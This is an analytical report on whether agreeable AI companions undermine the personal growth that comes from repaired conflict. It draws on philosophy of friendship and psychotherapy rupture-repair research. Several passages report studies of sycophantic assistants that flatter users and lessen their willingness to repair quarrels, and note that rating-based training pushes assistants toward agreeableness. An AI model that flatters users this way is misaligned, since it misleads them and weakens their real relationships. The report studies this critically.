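# Does Frictionless AI Companionship Undermine the Growth That Comes from Relational Friction?

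## Setting out the claim so that it can be tested

Many people now take their personal troubles to conversational AI systems. A woman who has quarrelled with a close friend over a cancelled holiday might tell ChatGPT what happened instead of ringing the friend. The replies are immediate and sympathetic, and they continue for as long as she types. She does not have to hear her friend's side or apologise. Critics think she has missed a chance to learn something that people mostly learn by making the awkward phone call. Defenders think she may have typed things she would have told no one else, and may ring the friend tomorrow in a better temper.

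In this report, relational friction means disagreement, misunderstanding, disappointment or unwelcome demands between people who have a relationship. Repair is what two people do to restore their cooperation and their bond after a falling-out. An assistant is a general-purpose conversational AI system, like the one in the example. It becomes an AI companion once someone uses it for an ongoing emotional relationship, whether or not the company built it for that. A companion is frictionless to the degree that it rarely disagrees, makes no demands and needs no repair. Developmental goods are the capacities and forms of relationship that a person gains by living through friction, such as perspective-taking, apology and tolerance of disappointment. The critics claim that relying on frictionless AI companions deprives people of developmental goods.

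### The argument as its authors make it

*Against frictionless AI* (Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, 2026), a comment in Communications Psychology, defines friction as the difficulty a person experiences while pursuing a goal, often together with frustration and corrective feedback. This is wider than relational friction, since it also covers a student stuck on an essay, which is the kind of case the paper starts with. People who struggle to retrieve and reorganise material understand and remember it better, so an AI system that supplies the finished answer removes some of the learning. The paper then applies this reasoning to relationships. Friends and partners disagree, let one another down, and want company when it is inconvenient. Coping with this gives people corrective feedback on their own mistakes and a shared history. AI companions agree with nearly everything, and their ease may crowd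 out harder relationships. Most of the experiments the paper cites concern intellectual work, and the social half of the case rests largely on an analogy with that work.

Zohar and colleagues argue that the benefits of friction follow an inverted U: very little friction brings little learning, meaning or motivation, a moderate amount brings the most, and too much is overwhelming. They recognise that the argument might otherwise seem to condemn washing machines as well. The curve comes from research on effort and meaning. In *Why a work challenge is a good thing*, Campbell, Chung and Inzlicht summarise preliminary evidence that people find more meaning in more challenging tasks, up to a point. That evidence concerns tasks, and Zohar and colleagues offer no measurements of the curve for friendships or marriages.

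The shape also makes the claim harder to test. Someone whose family shouts every night may already be past the peak, in which case an evening with an AI companion moves her towards it. Unless critics state beforehand how to measure friction and roughly where the peak lies, any result will fit the claim, because they can attribute harm to too little friction and benefit to relief from too much.

The argument also involves loneliness, which Zohar and colleagues compare to hunger and pain because it is an unpleasant signal that drives people to ring a neglected friend, accept an invitation or put more work into their relationships. A companion that soothes the feeling also removes that drive. But the evolutionary theory of loneliness developed by the psychologist John Cacioppo only partly supports this point. According to *Affective Neuroscience of Loneliness*, a review of such theories, Cacioppo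 held that the response is adaptive in the short term but harmful in the long term, when lonely people come to read ambiguous social cues negatively and behave in ways that undermine their connections. *This too shall pass?*, a paper on the choices of lonely consumers, likewise describes opposing motives to reconnect and to avoid others for self-protection. Soothing loneliness might therefore keep someone in their first month in a new city from making some friends, but make less difference to someone who has been lonely for ten years and no longer responds to the feeling by contacting people.

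Zohar and colleagues say the harm depends on a person's stage of life. They think it would be cruel to deny a companion to an 85-year-old widow without family or friends, or to someone whose disability confines them to the house. They worry about adolescents, who are still learning how to form friendships and romances and for whom the loss of corrective feedback matters more. Bloom had already expressed both views in a Nautilus interview, *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025). He recommended chatbots for people with dementia whom nobody visits, but feared that flattery without pushback could cause psychological damage to the young.

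Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, makes a narrower case in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a two-page commentary in Science. It accompanies *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), in which Cheng, Lee and colleagues found experimentally that a single exchange with an over-agreeable AI made people less willing to repair a conflict. Perry argues that accountability and moral growth come through social friction. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Perry said that advice from real people can produce friction that feels bad, "but we learn from it", and that the more distorted the feedback people receive, the less they know about navigating the real social world. This worry is about the accuracy of feedback, whereas Zohar and colleagues also value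 the effort itself. An assistant that told the woman plainly that she owed her friend an apology would partly meet Perry's objection, but it would do less to meet that of Zohar and colleagues, because she would still have skipped the phone call.

Both pieces are arguments and report no new data. The same is true of an essay that Lena Slachmuijlder, a specialist in digital peacebuilding, wrote for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute. She argues that AI systems offer care but have no needs of their own that could conflict with the user's, so people who rely on them lose their capacity for conflict and negotiation.

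*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a literature survey by Google researchers, gives another reason why assistants turn out agreeable. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of replies, and a rating given on the spot cannot measure how a year of such replies affects the person. The woman in the example would rate a soothing answer highly whether or not she ever rang her friend. The survey covers benefits as well as risks, and reports that rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI system can make a person more confident when the real one comes.

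### Four premises and what would refute them

The critics' case against frictionless companions needs four things to be true:

1. In human relationships, friction that people repair produces growth.
2. Assistants supply little friction of this kind.
3. Using assistants reduces or spoils people's dealings with friction from other people.
4. Nothing that users gain from the use makes up the loss.

Any one of the four premises could be false even if the other three are true. A reader who is 80 per cent confident in each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41 per cent confident that all four are true.

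Repairing friction would seem to contribute nothing to growth if people who had fallen out with friends and made up were no better at taking another's perspective, apologising or bearing disappointment than similar people whose friendships had stayed calm. The same would be true if the growth came from something that tends to accompany repair, such as already having a patient friend. Evidence that unresolved conflict harms people would not count against the premise, because the premise is about friction that people repair.

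It is easier to check how much friction assistants supply. Researchers can put the same quarrels to an assistant and to human advisers and count how often each takes the user's side. Equal counts would refute the premise as far as disagreement goes. They would not answer Slachmuijlder's point about needs, because an assistant that disagrees with the woman still hasn't lost a holiday and isn't waiting for an apology. The count also holds only for the models tested, and a developer can change how often a model disagrees from one release to the next.

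AI companionship could affect how people deal with one another in two ways. One is displacement, in which people spend time with, or confide in, an AI system instead of other people. The other is a change in how people behave when they are together. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such change, "norm leakage", in which habits from exchanges with AI, such as giving terse commands and expecting compliance, carry over into the treatment of people. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and says that nobody knows how long such effects last or how large they are outside the laboratory. It also allows that some users may practise patience or empathy with AI.

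A months-long trial would count heavily against both mechanisms if people with a companion kept seeing friends, confiding in them and making up with them as often as people without one, and treated them no worse. Some users already report a benefit. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, described the relationship as "a trial run" for human ones and credited it with making her more socially confident as she began college. Such a report would count against the premise if it held up in a comparison with people who had no companion, but on its own it is weak evidence, because starting college changes people's social lives anyway and she cannot know how she would have fared without the companion.

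The premise about gains is partly a matter of values. Relief from loneliness and a weakened habit of apologising have no common unit, so a study can measure both and people may still disagree about whether the relief is worth the loss. Evidence could still refute the premise for particular users by showing a large and lasting gain in people who lost little, such as those who had no friend to ring instead of talking to an assistant.

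### What a study can show

Much research on AI companions is correlational. Researchers ask people how much they use a companion and how often they see friends, then check whether the answers are related. They can find a relationship even when the companion has no effect. In a hypothetical town, 100 solitary residents see friends once a week and 100 sociable residents see friends four times a week. Sixty of the solitary residents and 20 of the sociable ones use an AI companion, which has no effect on anyone. The 80 users still see friends only 1.75 times a week on average, compared with 3 times for the 120 non-users.

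The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 (one falls in step as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (they rise in step). In this town, the correlation between using a companion and seeing friends is −0.41. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for statistically, which here is about 17 per cent. That entire share reflects who took up the companion rather than any effect the companion had.

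A randomised trial deals with this problem by assigning the companion at random. Each group would get about 50 solitary and 50 sociable residents, so both would start at about 2.5 meetings a week. A later difference would then come from the companion or from luck, and luck is a less likely explanation when the groups are larger.

Suppose now that the companion does have an effect, and that after two months its users see friends 2.2 times a week while the group without it still sees them 2.5 times. To compare results across studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around the average. The result is called the effect size, d. In this town the standard deviation is about 1.5 meetings, so d is −0.3 divided by 1.5, or −0.2. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though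 *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a guide for researchers, calls these values arbitrary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

For two groups of equal size, *Meaningful Associations Redux* converts d to r with the formula r = d / √(d² + 4). A d of 0.2 thus corresponds to an r of about 0.1, or 1 per cent of the variation. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out that a small effect that recurs often can have a greater cumulative impact than a large, rare one. Some people talk to a companion every evening, so even a small effect could add up, but a trial has to measure whether it does.

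A trial's result also depends on its comparison condition, meaning what the other group did. The invented companion users, at 2.2 meetings a week, look quite different beside different groups:

| What the other group did | Its meetings per week | d for the companion | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | −0.2 | Having a companion at all |
| Kept a diary | 2.2 | 0 | Whether the companion does more than writing would |
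| Used a companion that challenges them | 2.35 | −0.1 | Whether agreeableness matters |
| Talked with a human volunteer | 2.8 | −0.4 | An AI system against a person |

Only the comparison with a challenging companion isolates the lack of disagreement. Gu and colleagues describe experiments by Tey and colleagues that instead isolate the effect of what people believe about their partner. All 1,261 participants talked with GPT-4, but the researchers presented it to some as an AI and to others as a person called Alex. Those who thought they had talked to an AI later judged an unrelated person's work more harshly (d = 0.24). This result cannot show whether an agreeable AI does more damage than an argumentative one, or whether either does more damage than not using AI. Gu and colleagues decline to draw a causal conclusion from a four-week study in which heavier users socialised less with people,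 because no group in it went without AI.

Less demanding comparisons tend to produce larger effects, according to *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*. A waiting list controls for people who would have recovered anyway, but not for the treated group's expectation of benefit. *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, which pools results from many trials, puts the effect of group therapy at g = 0.89 against waiting lists or minimal attention (g is read like d), but at 0.28 against usual treatment and −0.12 against active controls, neither distinguishable from zero.

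Bloom asks for the same discipline with chatbots. He argued in the Nautilus interview that the number of people who become depressed or delusional after talking to one means little until it is compared with the number who do so after talking to a therapist, their mother or their best friend. For the woman with the cancelled holiday, the relevant comparison depends on what she would otherwise have done that evening. A trial comparing the assistant with ringing the friend and one comparing it with brooding alone could both be sound and still produce opposite results.

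## Deciding which losses would matter

A trial could show that people with an AI companion apologise less often than people without one, but not that this is a loss. People who own calculators do less long division, for example, and few people consider that a loss.

Critics who value friction may be making either of two claims. The instrumental claim is that friction builds skills, as when people get better at apologising because they have had to do it. Anything else that built those skills would do as well, including an AI system that played an angry friend. The constitutive claim is that some goods consist in being answered by someone who could have refused, disagreed or left, so no substitute could supply them. Forgiveness is a clear example, because only the friend who lost the holiday can forgive the woman who cancelled it, and the friend's forgiveness would mean little if she had been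 unable to withhold it.

Developers could address the instrumental claim by building a better assistant, but not the constitutive claim. If the constitutive claim is true, the main question is whether people who use assistants still turn to one another.

We can test both claims with a single remark. Suppose the woman did cancel the holiday, and her friend tells her on the phone, "You let people down and then explain why it was reasonable," which she did not want to hear. Now suppose she types her side of the story to the assistant instead of calling her friend, and it replies in exactly those words.

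### Friendship and being answered

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished friendships based on usefulness or pleasure from friendships of character, in which good people love each other for who they are and each wants the other's good for the other's sake. He thought such friends become better people together, partly because they "correct each other's deficiencies". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, just about every philosophical account of friendship still includes mutual care. For Aristotle, the friend's remark is an act of friendship if she makes it because she wants the woman to be a better person. The assistant's remark may be just as accurate, but it is not an act of friendship unless the assistant can want something for her.

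*The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) points to less demanding accounts in the Epicurean and Confucian traditions, in which unequal relationships, such as those between mentor and pupil or parent and child, have moral worth. Equal give and take may therefore be too strict a requirement. But mentors and parents can still disagree, refuse or feel hurt, so even a very unequal relationship can involve another person.

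Most of the debate concerns whether an AI system could care about its user. *With Friends Like These* (Lott and Hasselberger, 2025) asks whether the user could care about the AI system in the way that friendship requires. Lott and Hasselberger think this is impossible because current systems have no good of their own, meaning that nothing can go well or badly for them in their own right. They imagine Lamentbot, a chatbot that plays a miserable man so that trainee therapists can practise. A virus that made the character cheerful would break the program without curing anyone. An AI companion therefore cannot call for patience, forgiveness or sacrifice, and users do not strengthen those virtues by looking after it. The friend who lost a holiday makes a claim on the woman with that remark, whereas an assistant that says the same thing only tells her that someone else has a claim.

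This argument depends on a contestable view about which things have a good of their own. People also breed dogs to suit human purposes, and Lott and Hasselberger answer this objection by saying that dogs, unlike tools, are living beings. Being designed for human purposes is therefore not enough to show that something lacks a good of its own, and someone who thinks a non-living system could have interests need not accept the argument's conclusion about that system.

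Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett argue that a willingness to let a friend change you is central to close friendship. Lippitt (2007), in *Cracking the mirror*, quotes their example of Judy, who teases John about always liking to be right. John comes to see himself through her eyes, his insistence becomes a running joke between them, and he takes himself less seriously. Cocking and Kennett call this process "interpretation". Friends also direct each other, meaning that one friend's interests give the other a reason to act. In *Intimate Relations*, Baltzly and Kennett describe going ten-pin bowling on a friend's whim, simply because she is a friend.

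An assistant can supply part of this. If it stores earlier conversations, it could point out the woman's habit and joke about it for months. But it has no desire of its own to go bowling. Baltzly and Kennett deny that psychotherapy is friendship, because the influence runs one way and the relationship ends once the patient is better. A relationship with an assistant has no such end point, but the influence is still uneven, since the woman can't correct the assistant about how it treats its own friends.

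Baltzly and Kennett also consider Dan and Bill, who have played pool on Thursdays for years and hardly try to change each other. They concede that mutual influence tends to settle down over time, so two people can be close friends with hardly any friction. Unlike the user of an AI companion, though, Dan has a friend who could object next Thursday. The constitutive claim is about the possibility of objection, so counting disagreements can neither confirm nor refute it.

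Another argument for the claim rests on recognition, which roughly means people treating each other as having standing. Honneth (1998), in *Recognition*, credits Hegel with the thought that self-consciousness depends on it. The *Translator's Introduction to Axel Honneth, The Struggle for Recognition* summarises Honneth's own theory that people acquire self-confidence, self-respect and self-esteem only "through being granted recognition by someone whom one also recognizes". When the friend complains, she treats the woman as someone who can answer for what she did, and the woman, by listening, treats her friend as someone entitled to complain. Neither happens if the words come from an assistant without standing of its own. But part of Honneth's theory is instrumental, because it concerns how people acquire self-respect. If shy teenagers gained lasting self-respect from talking to a companion,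 mutual recognition would not be the only way to acquire it.

Assistants do sometimes refuse. In 2023 and 2024 Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, tightened its content filters, and characters that users had known for months became evasive or would not discuss subjects they had discussed before. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) explains how this differs from a friend's refusal. It argues that the norms of personal relationships presuppose that each party's contributions come from within the relationship, and that no outsider can dictate how either party behaves or replace either one while the relationship continues. Parents can ask a nanny to be stricter about bedtimes, but they cannot rewrite her temperament. A companion's provider can do that overnight, and can swap the underlying model while the chat history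 continues. Users could complain to their Character.AI characters, but the characters had not made the change and could not answer for it, so users had no way to repair the friction.

Lange's argument does not depend on whether AI systems have feelings, and it would no longer apply to a system that was independent enough of its provider. Running an open model on a home computer would not be enough. The company would lose its power over the companion, but the user could then rewrite it, which makes it even less like a friend who might leave. The woman's friend took a risk by speaking, because the woman might have hung up for good, but nobody took a risk when the assistant produced the same sentence.

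### Danaher's case for robot friends

The philosopher John Danaher disputes much of this. In an essay published by the IEET, a technology ethics think tank, before assistants like ChatGPT existed, he accepts for the sake of argument that friendship of character requires shared values, honesty, equality and varied activities together. He then points out that nobody has direct access to a friend's inner life, so people judge whether friends care about them by what those friends say and do. If a robot performed as well, they would have the same grounds for calling it a friend. Danaher made the case at length in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). Others have since challenged the traditional requirements. In *Human-AI friendship*, Weijers and Munn reject the condition that a friend must feel something like love. In *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, Helen Ryland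 argues that friendship comes in degrees and that people could already have some degree of it with social robots.

The argument from performance rests on a confusion between friendship and evidence of friendship. Suppose the woman discovers that for ten years her mother has been paying the friend to be kind to her. She would think that she had lost something, or had never had it, although the kindness was flawless. Danaher himself says that deceit is worse in a friendship of character than in a tennis partnership, where a partner's lies about his job leave the tennis as good as ever. He could answer that the discovery is only one more piece of behaviour, but it upsets the woman because of what it reveals about the previous ten years.

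Danaher's other argument is stronger. A robot can be worth having without being a friend of character, since people also value friends who are merely useful or pleasant. Even if the constitutive claim is true and there is something a companion cannot give, it does not follow that having one takes anything away. A woman who talks to an assistant one day and calls her friend the next still has the friend. Danaher thinks the worry that easy relationships with robots will make people shallower with one another is overstated, and he suggests that treating robots as if they were human might even train empathy. Neither he nor his critics settle by argument how these relationships will affect the way people treat one another.

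Philosophers have also been too confident before about what friendship needs. Cocking and Matthews argued, when most online communication was text, that close friendship was psychologically impossible in a purely virtual setting. People who have made close friends by text would disagree. Neither an AI companion nor a kind stranger can forgive the woman for the cancelled holiday, so the constitutive claim is safest when limited to goods like forgiveness, which plainly depend on who gives them.

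### Losing moral skills

The main philosophical source for the instrumental claim is Vallor's *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Vallor borrows the idea of deskilling from sociologists of work, who described how twentieth-century automation devalued the skills of machinists and artisans while creating demand for new skills elsewhere. She argues that communications technology could likewise weaken people's moral skills. She regards those skills as prerequisites for practical wisdom, so people who lost them would also become worse at judging what a situation requires. The same technology could also teach new moral skills, but she thought market and cultural forces were working against this. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), she adds that automation has historically led to richer kinds of work eventually, but that existing conditions may disrupt this pattern.

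The assistant's remark might well teach the woman to notice her habit. She may accept it more easily than she would from her friend, because she isn't defending herself. But it gives her no practice at staying on the line while someone she has hurt is angry, or at finding a reply that keeps the friendship going. A role-play in which the assistant played the friend could give her some of that practice. How much she loses by skipping the call also depends on how often she has such conversations anyway. At forty, she may have had hundreds and so lose less than a fourteen-year-old who has had three.

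Vallor proposes deskilling as a hypothesis and illustrates it with automated weapons, new media and social robots, but she does not measure it. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, accepts that technology could cause ethical deskilling, but thinks this is more likely to happen through changes in what institutions can do than through stunted individual character. Applying this to friendship would mean looking at shared customs as well as at users. If everyone in a group of friends came to expect the others to take their troubles to an assistant, ringing late at night might start to seem rude, and even a friend who had never used an assistant would have fewer people to ring.

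### Objections to valuing friction

Zohar and colleagues answer the objection that their argument would also condemn washing machines, power steering and spellcheckers in two ways. They reply first that AI takes over intellectual and especially creative work, whereas older machines took over physical or clerical work. Their second reply is that older machines removed tedium from which people learned little, while AI also removes useful struggle. The first reply hardly applies to companions, because making up with a friend is not creative work. The second shows that someone can value friction without opposing washing machines, but it counts against companions only if they remove useful struggle, which the critics have to establish.

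The two claims explain the difference better. Washing shirts by hand builds no skill that people with washing machines still need, and a shirt is just as clean even though the machine could not have refused to wash it. Spellcheckers are a closer case, since people who rely on them may spell worse, but that matters little as long as they have one whenever they write. An AI assistant will often be unavailable, or no use, when a friend is in tears in front of them.

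Much friction is cruelty or drudgery and teaches nothing. The critics can accept this, since their case concerns friction that people repair, and there is evidence that some conflict harms couples. Baltzly and Kennett offer a way to tell which friction is worth keeping. They say that a man who beats his partner and professes to love her lacks any disposition to let her lead or interpret him, and that such violence often comes from wanting her to behave in regimented ways. He wants to correct her without being corrected himself. But mutual influence does not guarantee growth. In another of their examples, Bob lies to the police to give the woman he loves an alibi for a theft.

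Bluntness is not valuable in itself either. In *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur*, an essay on telling flatterers from friends, Plutarch held that a friend's frankness addresses errors the person is actually making, and that it stings but cleans, like honey on a sore. He also describes people who flatter by pretending to reprove. When Alexander the Great gave a jester lavish presents, Agis of Argos protested loudly, then told the angry king how much it troubled him to see sons of Zeus favour flatterers. An AI assistant could do much the same by sternly telling the woman that her real fault is caring too much about other people.

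Adults may also choose ease, and nobody has to justify a quiet evening. In a thesis on friendship with robots, Hornsby distinguishes users who falsely believe that a robot is their friend from users who knowingly play at friendship. The second group's choice seems to deserve more deference, since they know what they are choosing. Lange replies that a companion's memory and warm persona lead people to expect commitment from it even when they know it is an AI system, but does not test this psychological prediction. Lange's complaint is against the companies that design companions, so the user's right to choose does not answer it. The woman is also free to prefer the assistant's company, but she still owes her friend an apology.

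The burden of friction also falls unequally. The instrumental claim supports a sister who objects to taking all of her family's difficult phone calls, even though praise of friction can sound like an instruction to keep taking them. She has had years of practice and would learn little from another call, while her brother, who never picks up, would learn a good deal. Danaher argues that as populations age, it is probably impossible, and unfair, to expect a shrinking younger generation to do all the caring, and that some help from robots might improve the human relationships involved. A father who no longer needs his daughter to manage his pills can argue with her on more equal terms.

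### A test for friction worth keeping

We can judge a particular piece of friction by imagining it gone, with the practical result unchanged, and asking what people would lose. If they would lose nothing, the friction is worth losing. If they would lose practice at a skill, it is worth keeping for those who will need that skill when no assistant can help them, unless they get enough practice some other way. If they would lose a particular person's response, nothing else will replace it. The one exception is friction from someone who could listen to a complaint in return but refuses to, which is worth losing even if it might teach something.

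| Friction | What would be missing without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Telling twelve relatives the same medical news | Little in the retelling, though perhaps two or three of the conversations | Let an assistant draft the message, but ring the two or three |
| Finding the words for an apology | Practice | Keep for someone who rarely apologises; matters less for someone who does it often |
| A friend's unwelcome correction | Her complaint, and the chance to answer it | Keep |
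| A partner who shouts and will not hear a complaint | Nothing that justifies it | Lose |

By this test, the woman loses little by spending the evening with the assistant if she calls her friend the next day. If she feels so much better that she never calls, she misses whatever her friend would have said, and her friend never gets the apology.

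## Checking whether repaired ruptures help in therapy

The critics' first premise is that people grow through friction that they repair. Psychotherapy is a convenient place to check this because it leaves records that friendships seldom do. Clients and therapists meet every week and often record their sessions, and clients fill in questionnaires about the relationship and their symptoms. Researchers can therefore look for quarrels and awkward silences and see how the clients who had them fared.

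Unlike a friend, a therapist is trained to handle friction and needs nothing from the client in return. Finding that repaired friction helps in therapy would therefore show only that it can help under favourable conditions. If it didn't help even there, the critics would need to explain why. The studies also mostly measure symptoms and interpersonal problems, not how well someone apologises.

### The working alliance and its ruptures

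The psychologist Edward Bordin defined the working alliance in 1979 as the agreement between therapist and client on goals and tasks, together with the bond between them. Researchers apply this definition to most kinds of therapy. A client disagrees with her therapist about goals if she wants quick relief from panic attacks and the therapist wants her to gain insight into them. She disagrees about tasks if she sees no point in the exercises, and the bond is strained if she feels patronised. *The role of interpersonal coordination dynamics in alliance rupture and repair processes*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients that found a correlation of 0.28 between the strength of the alliance and the outcome of treatment. *Dropout and therapeutic alliance* (2010), which covers 11 studies, found that clients with weaker alliances are also more likely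 to drop out (d = 0.55).

A rupture is a breakdown in this collaboration or a strain in the bond. The psychologists Jeremy Safran and J. Christopher Muran developed the best-known model of how ruptures happen and how people repair them. It distinguishes withdrawal, in which someone moves away from the other person or from the work, from confrontation, in which someone moves against them. *Confessions of a New York rupture researcher* (Muran, 2019) describes withdrawal as seeking closeness at the expense of one's own agency, and confrontation as seeking agency at the expense of closeness. The signs of withdrawal include minimal answers, changes of subject and deference, so a client can be pleasant during a rupture.

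Confrontation is easier to spot. Muran describes a young woman who came to a session excited that the singer M.I.A. had made a rude gesture during the Super Bowl half-time show. Her therapist had not heard about it, and she told him that he didn't care about what mattered to her. She then became anxious about how he would take her anger. He acknowledged that he had disappointed her and asked about the anxiety. She eventually said that he sometimes failed to take her seriously, and that she both wished and feared to be "an empowered woman".

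### How a repair works

In Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter's *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2011), simple repairs include clearing up a misunderstanding, explaining the reason for a task or changing the task. More ambitious repairs use the rupture to find out what the client expects from other people. The therapist points out the rupture, the two explore how each experienced it, and the client comes to express a need she had been holding back. Much of this depends on metacommunication, which means talking about the conversation while it is going on.

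Suppose the woman who cancelled the holiday has been seeing a therapist for two months. She explains at length why she had to cancel, and he says her friend must have been very disappointed. "Yes, you're probably right," she says, and begins to describe the hotel's refund policy in a flat voice. He tells her that he seems to have lost her when he mentioned her friend, and asks how the remark sounded. She says it was fine. He says he may have taken her friend's side before he had properly heard hers. After a pause, she says she knew he would, because everybody does, and that when it happens she usually agrees and then stops coming.

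He asks what she wanted from him. She says she wanted him to ask why she cancelled. She couldn't afford the trip and was ashamed to tell anyone. He admits he hadn't thought of money and says he can see why she kept quiet, but he still thinks her friend was disappointed. She replies, a little crossly, that she knows.

According to the model, this might do her good beyond that afternoon. She expects people who disagree with her to lose interest in her side, and she usually withdraws before she finds out whether they will. This time she complained, and the therapist neither took offence nor gave up his opinion. If he had dropped his opinion as soon as she objected, she might have learned only that complaining makes people give way. Muran writes that a repair can show a client that the world is negotiable and that other people have minds of their own. He compares ruptures to the mismatches that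 researchers find in ordinary play between mothers and infants.

An agreeable reply to her first account, such as "It sounds as though you did what you had to", would have spared her the bad moment, and she would probably have felt better. But she would have had no reason to complain, and her expectation would have gone untested. An agreeable listener could also have missed the rupture after it began. "You're probably right" looks like agreement, especially when typed, and someone who took it at face value would have gone on to discuss refunds. Therapists can make the same mistake, and whether developers can build a chatbot that avoids it is a separate question.

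Safran and colleagues describe a real client, Liz, whose sessions went smoothly for much the same reason. She was 26, with a history of depression and relationships with domineering men. Her therapist noticed that he kept asking her concrete questions to keep the sessions going, and that she seemed uninvolved in what she was telling him. When he raised this, she said that he was the doctor, so he was in charge. She had been trying to work out what he wanted so that she wouldn't disappoint him. She did the same with boyfriends and later resented them.

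Cases like this make the model plausible, but they cannot show how often repair has such effects. The evidence for the sequence of steps is thin. Muran says he and Safran based it on 16 sessions from eight cases. He also says that their two main publications on it have more than 2,000 citations, and that he regrets never running a large study to verify it.

### Finding the ruptures

Researchers get very different counts of ruptures depending on how they detect them. They can ask the patient and therapist after a session whether there was any tension, misunderstanding, conflict or disagreement. In a trial with 128 patients with personality disorders, 37 per cent of the patients and 56 per cent of the therapists reported a rupture during the first six sessions. Researchers can also have observers code recordings or transcripts. In a study of 151 sessions with five patients, which Safran and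 colleagues review, the patients reported ruptures in 42 per cent of sessions and the observers found them in 77 per cent. The two sets of reports were not significantly related, so the observers were not just finding the ruptures the patients reported plus some others.

The easiest way to detect ruptures is to infer them from alliance questionnaires that clients fill in repeatedly. A sudden fall in the score counts as a rupture, and a return to roughly the old level counts as a repair. One team required the score to fall by at least one point and then, within three to five sessions, recover to within a quarter of a point of its earlier level. Other teams have used different thresholds, and Muran's table of such studies gives rates from 25 to 68 per cent of cases.

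Muran is sceptical about treating these dips as ruptures. Some of the studies did not measure the alliance after every session, and a general questionnaire completed afterwards cannot show that a rupture was repaired. He also asks whether clients' ratings measure the alliance or compliance. In one of his studies, friendly, submissive patients reported better early alliances, and Liz might well have rated hers highly too.

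The method also determines what "no rupture" means. In the studies that Muran reviews, observers using two coding systems found withdrawal in every session, so a client whose questionnaire scores never dipped probably still experienced some friction. None of these studies includes a group whose therapists behaved like a frictionless companion.

### What the pooled studies found

The earliest meta-analysis of repair, by Safran and colleagues, combined three studies with 148 patients. All three identified ruptures and repairs from changes in alliance scores, then compared the outcomes of patients who had a repaired rupture with those of other patients. The combined correlation between repair and better outcomes was 0.24, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.09 to 0.39. Only the smallest study, with 25 patients, had an interval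 that excluded zero on its own.

Eubanks, Muran and Safran later expanded this analysis to 11 studies with 1,314 patients, publishing it in 2018 and again in a 2019 book chapter also titled *Repairing Alliance Ruptures*. They compared patients whose ruptures were repaired with patients whose ruptures were not, and found a correlation of 0.29 between repair and good outcome, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.47.

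Neither analysis tests whether ruptures go with better or worse results. *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026) does, using only studies that measured ruptures directly. Across four studies with 301 clients, more or stronger ruptures went with worse outcomes (r = −0.21). The analysis did not cover repair, and it left out another 23 studies that met its other criteria but reported no usable figure. Results also varied within studies. In one study of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder, more ruptures in the fifteenth session went with worse symptoms but better social functioning.

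A device called the binomial effect size display turns such correlations into success rates. It imagines two groups of equal size, supposes that half of all the clients do well, and separates the groups' success rates by the size of the correlation:

| Comparison | r | Illustrative success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired ruptures against unrepaired ruptures | 0.29 | 64.5% against 35.5% |
| More ruptures against fewer ruptures | −0.21 | 39.5% against 60.5% |

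No study observed these percentages, and they do not mean that repairing every rupture would help 29 more clients in every 100. Clients who are already improving may find it easier to make up with their therapists, and those who are getting worse may quarrel with them more. Some clients also start with an advantage. *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* (Schenk, Fürer and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which patients with more severe personality problems before treatment had fewer repaired ruptures. The same difficulty arose in the invented town of companion users.

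The timing of measurement adds to the doubt. Schenk and colleagues report that in the larger meta-analysis the correlation was only 0.13 for repair measured in early sessions, but 0.38 for repair measured across the whole treatment. They find this encouraging because late sessions may better reflect what therapist and client have built together. But by then many clients also know whether they are getting better, which may affect their view of the therapist.

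### Training therapists to repair

Experiments could settle the direction of cause. Researchers can't assign clients to have their ruptures repaired, but they can train some therapists in repair and compare their clients with those of other therapists. Safran and colleagues pooled eight studies of therapists who had received such training or supervision, and found that their clients showed a very large improvement from the start of treatment to the end (r = 0.65). Most of that improvement would have happened without the training, because in the seven studies with a comparison condition, the advantage of training was only 0.15. It was 0.11 when the researchers excluded one small study that had used a waiting list.

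In the newer analysis, Eubanks, Muran and Safran examined six studies with 276 trainees and again found a correlation of 0.11. This time it was not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.30), so the training may have no effect or a modest benefit. The effect was stronger in brief treatments, in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and in samples with fewer patients with personality disorders. The last result fits the model poorly, because under the model people with the most trouble in relationships should benefit most.

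Repair could still help patients even if training therapists in it has weak results, because the training may not make them good at it. Boswell, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training*, point out that there is little precise evidence about which way of repairing suits which kind of rupture. In a trial by Muran's group, though, training did change behaviour. Therapists began a 30-session course of CBT and received the training after either eight or 16 sessions. Afterwards, they were more affirming and expressive and less critical and controlling, while their patients expressed themselves more and appeased less. The change in patients is close to what the model predicts, but they could have been responding either to better repair or simply to kinder therapists.

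### Repaired ruptures against no ruptures

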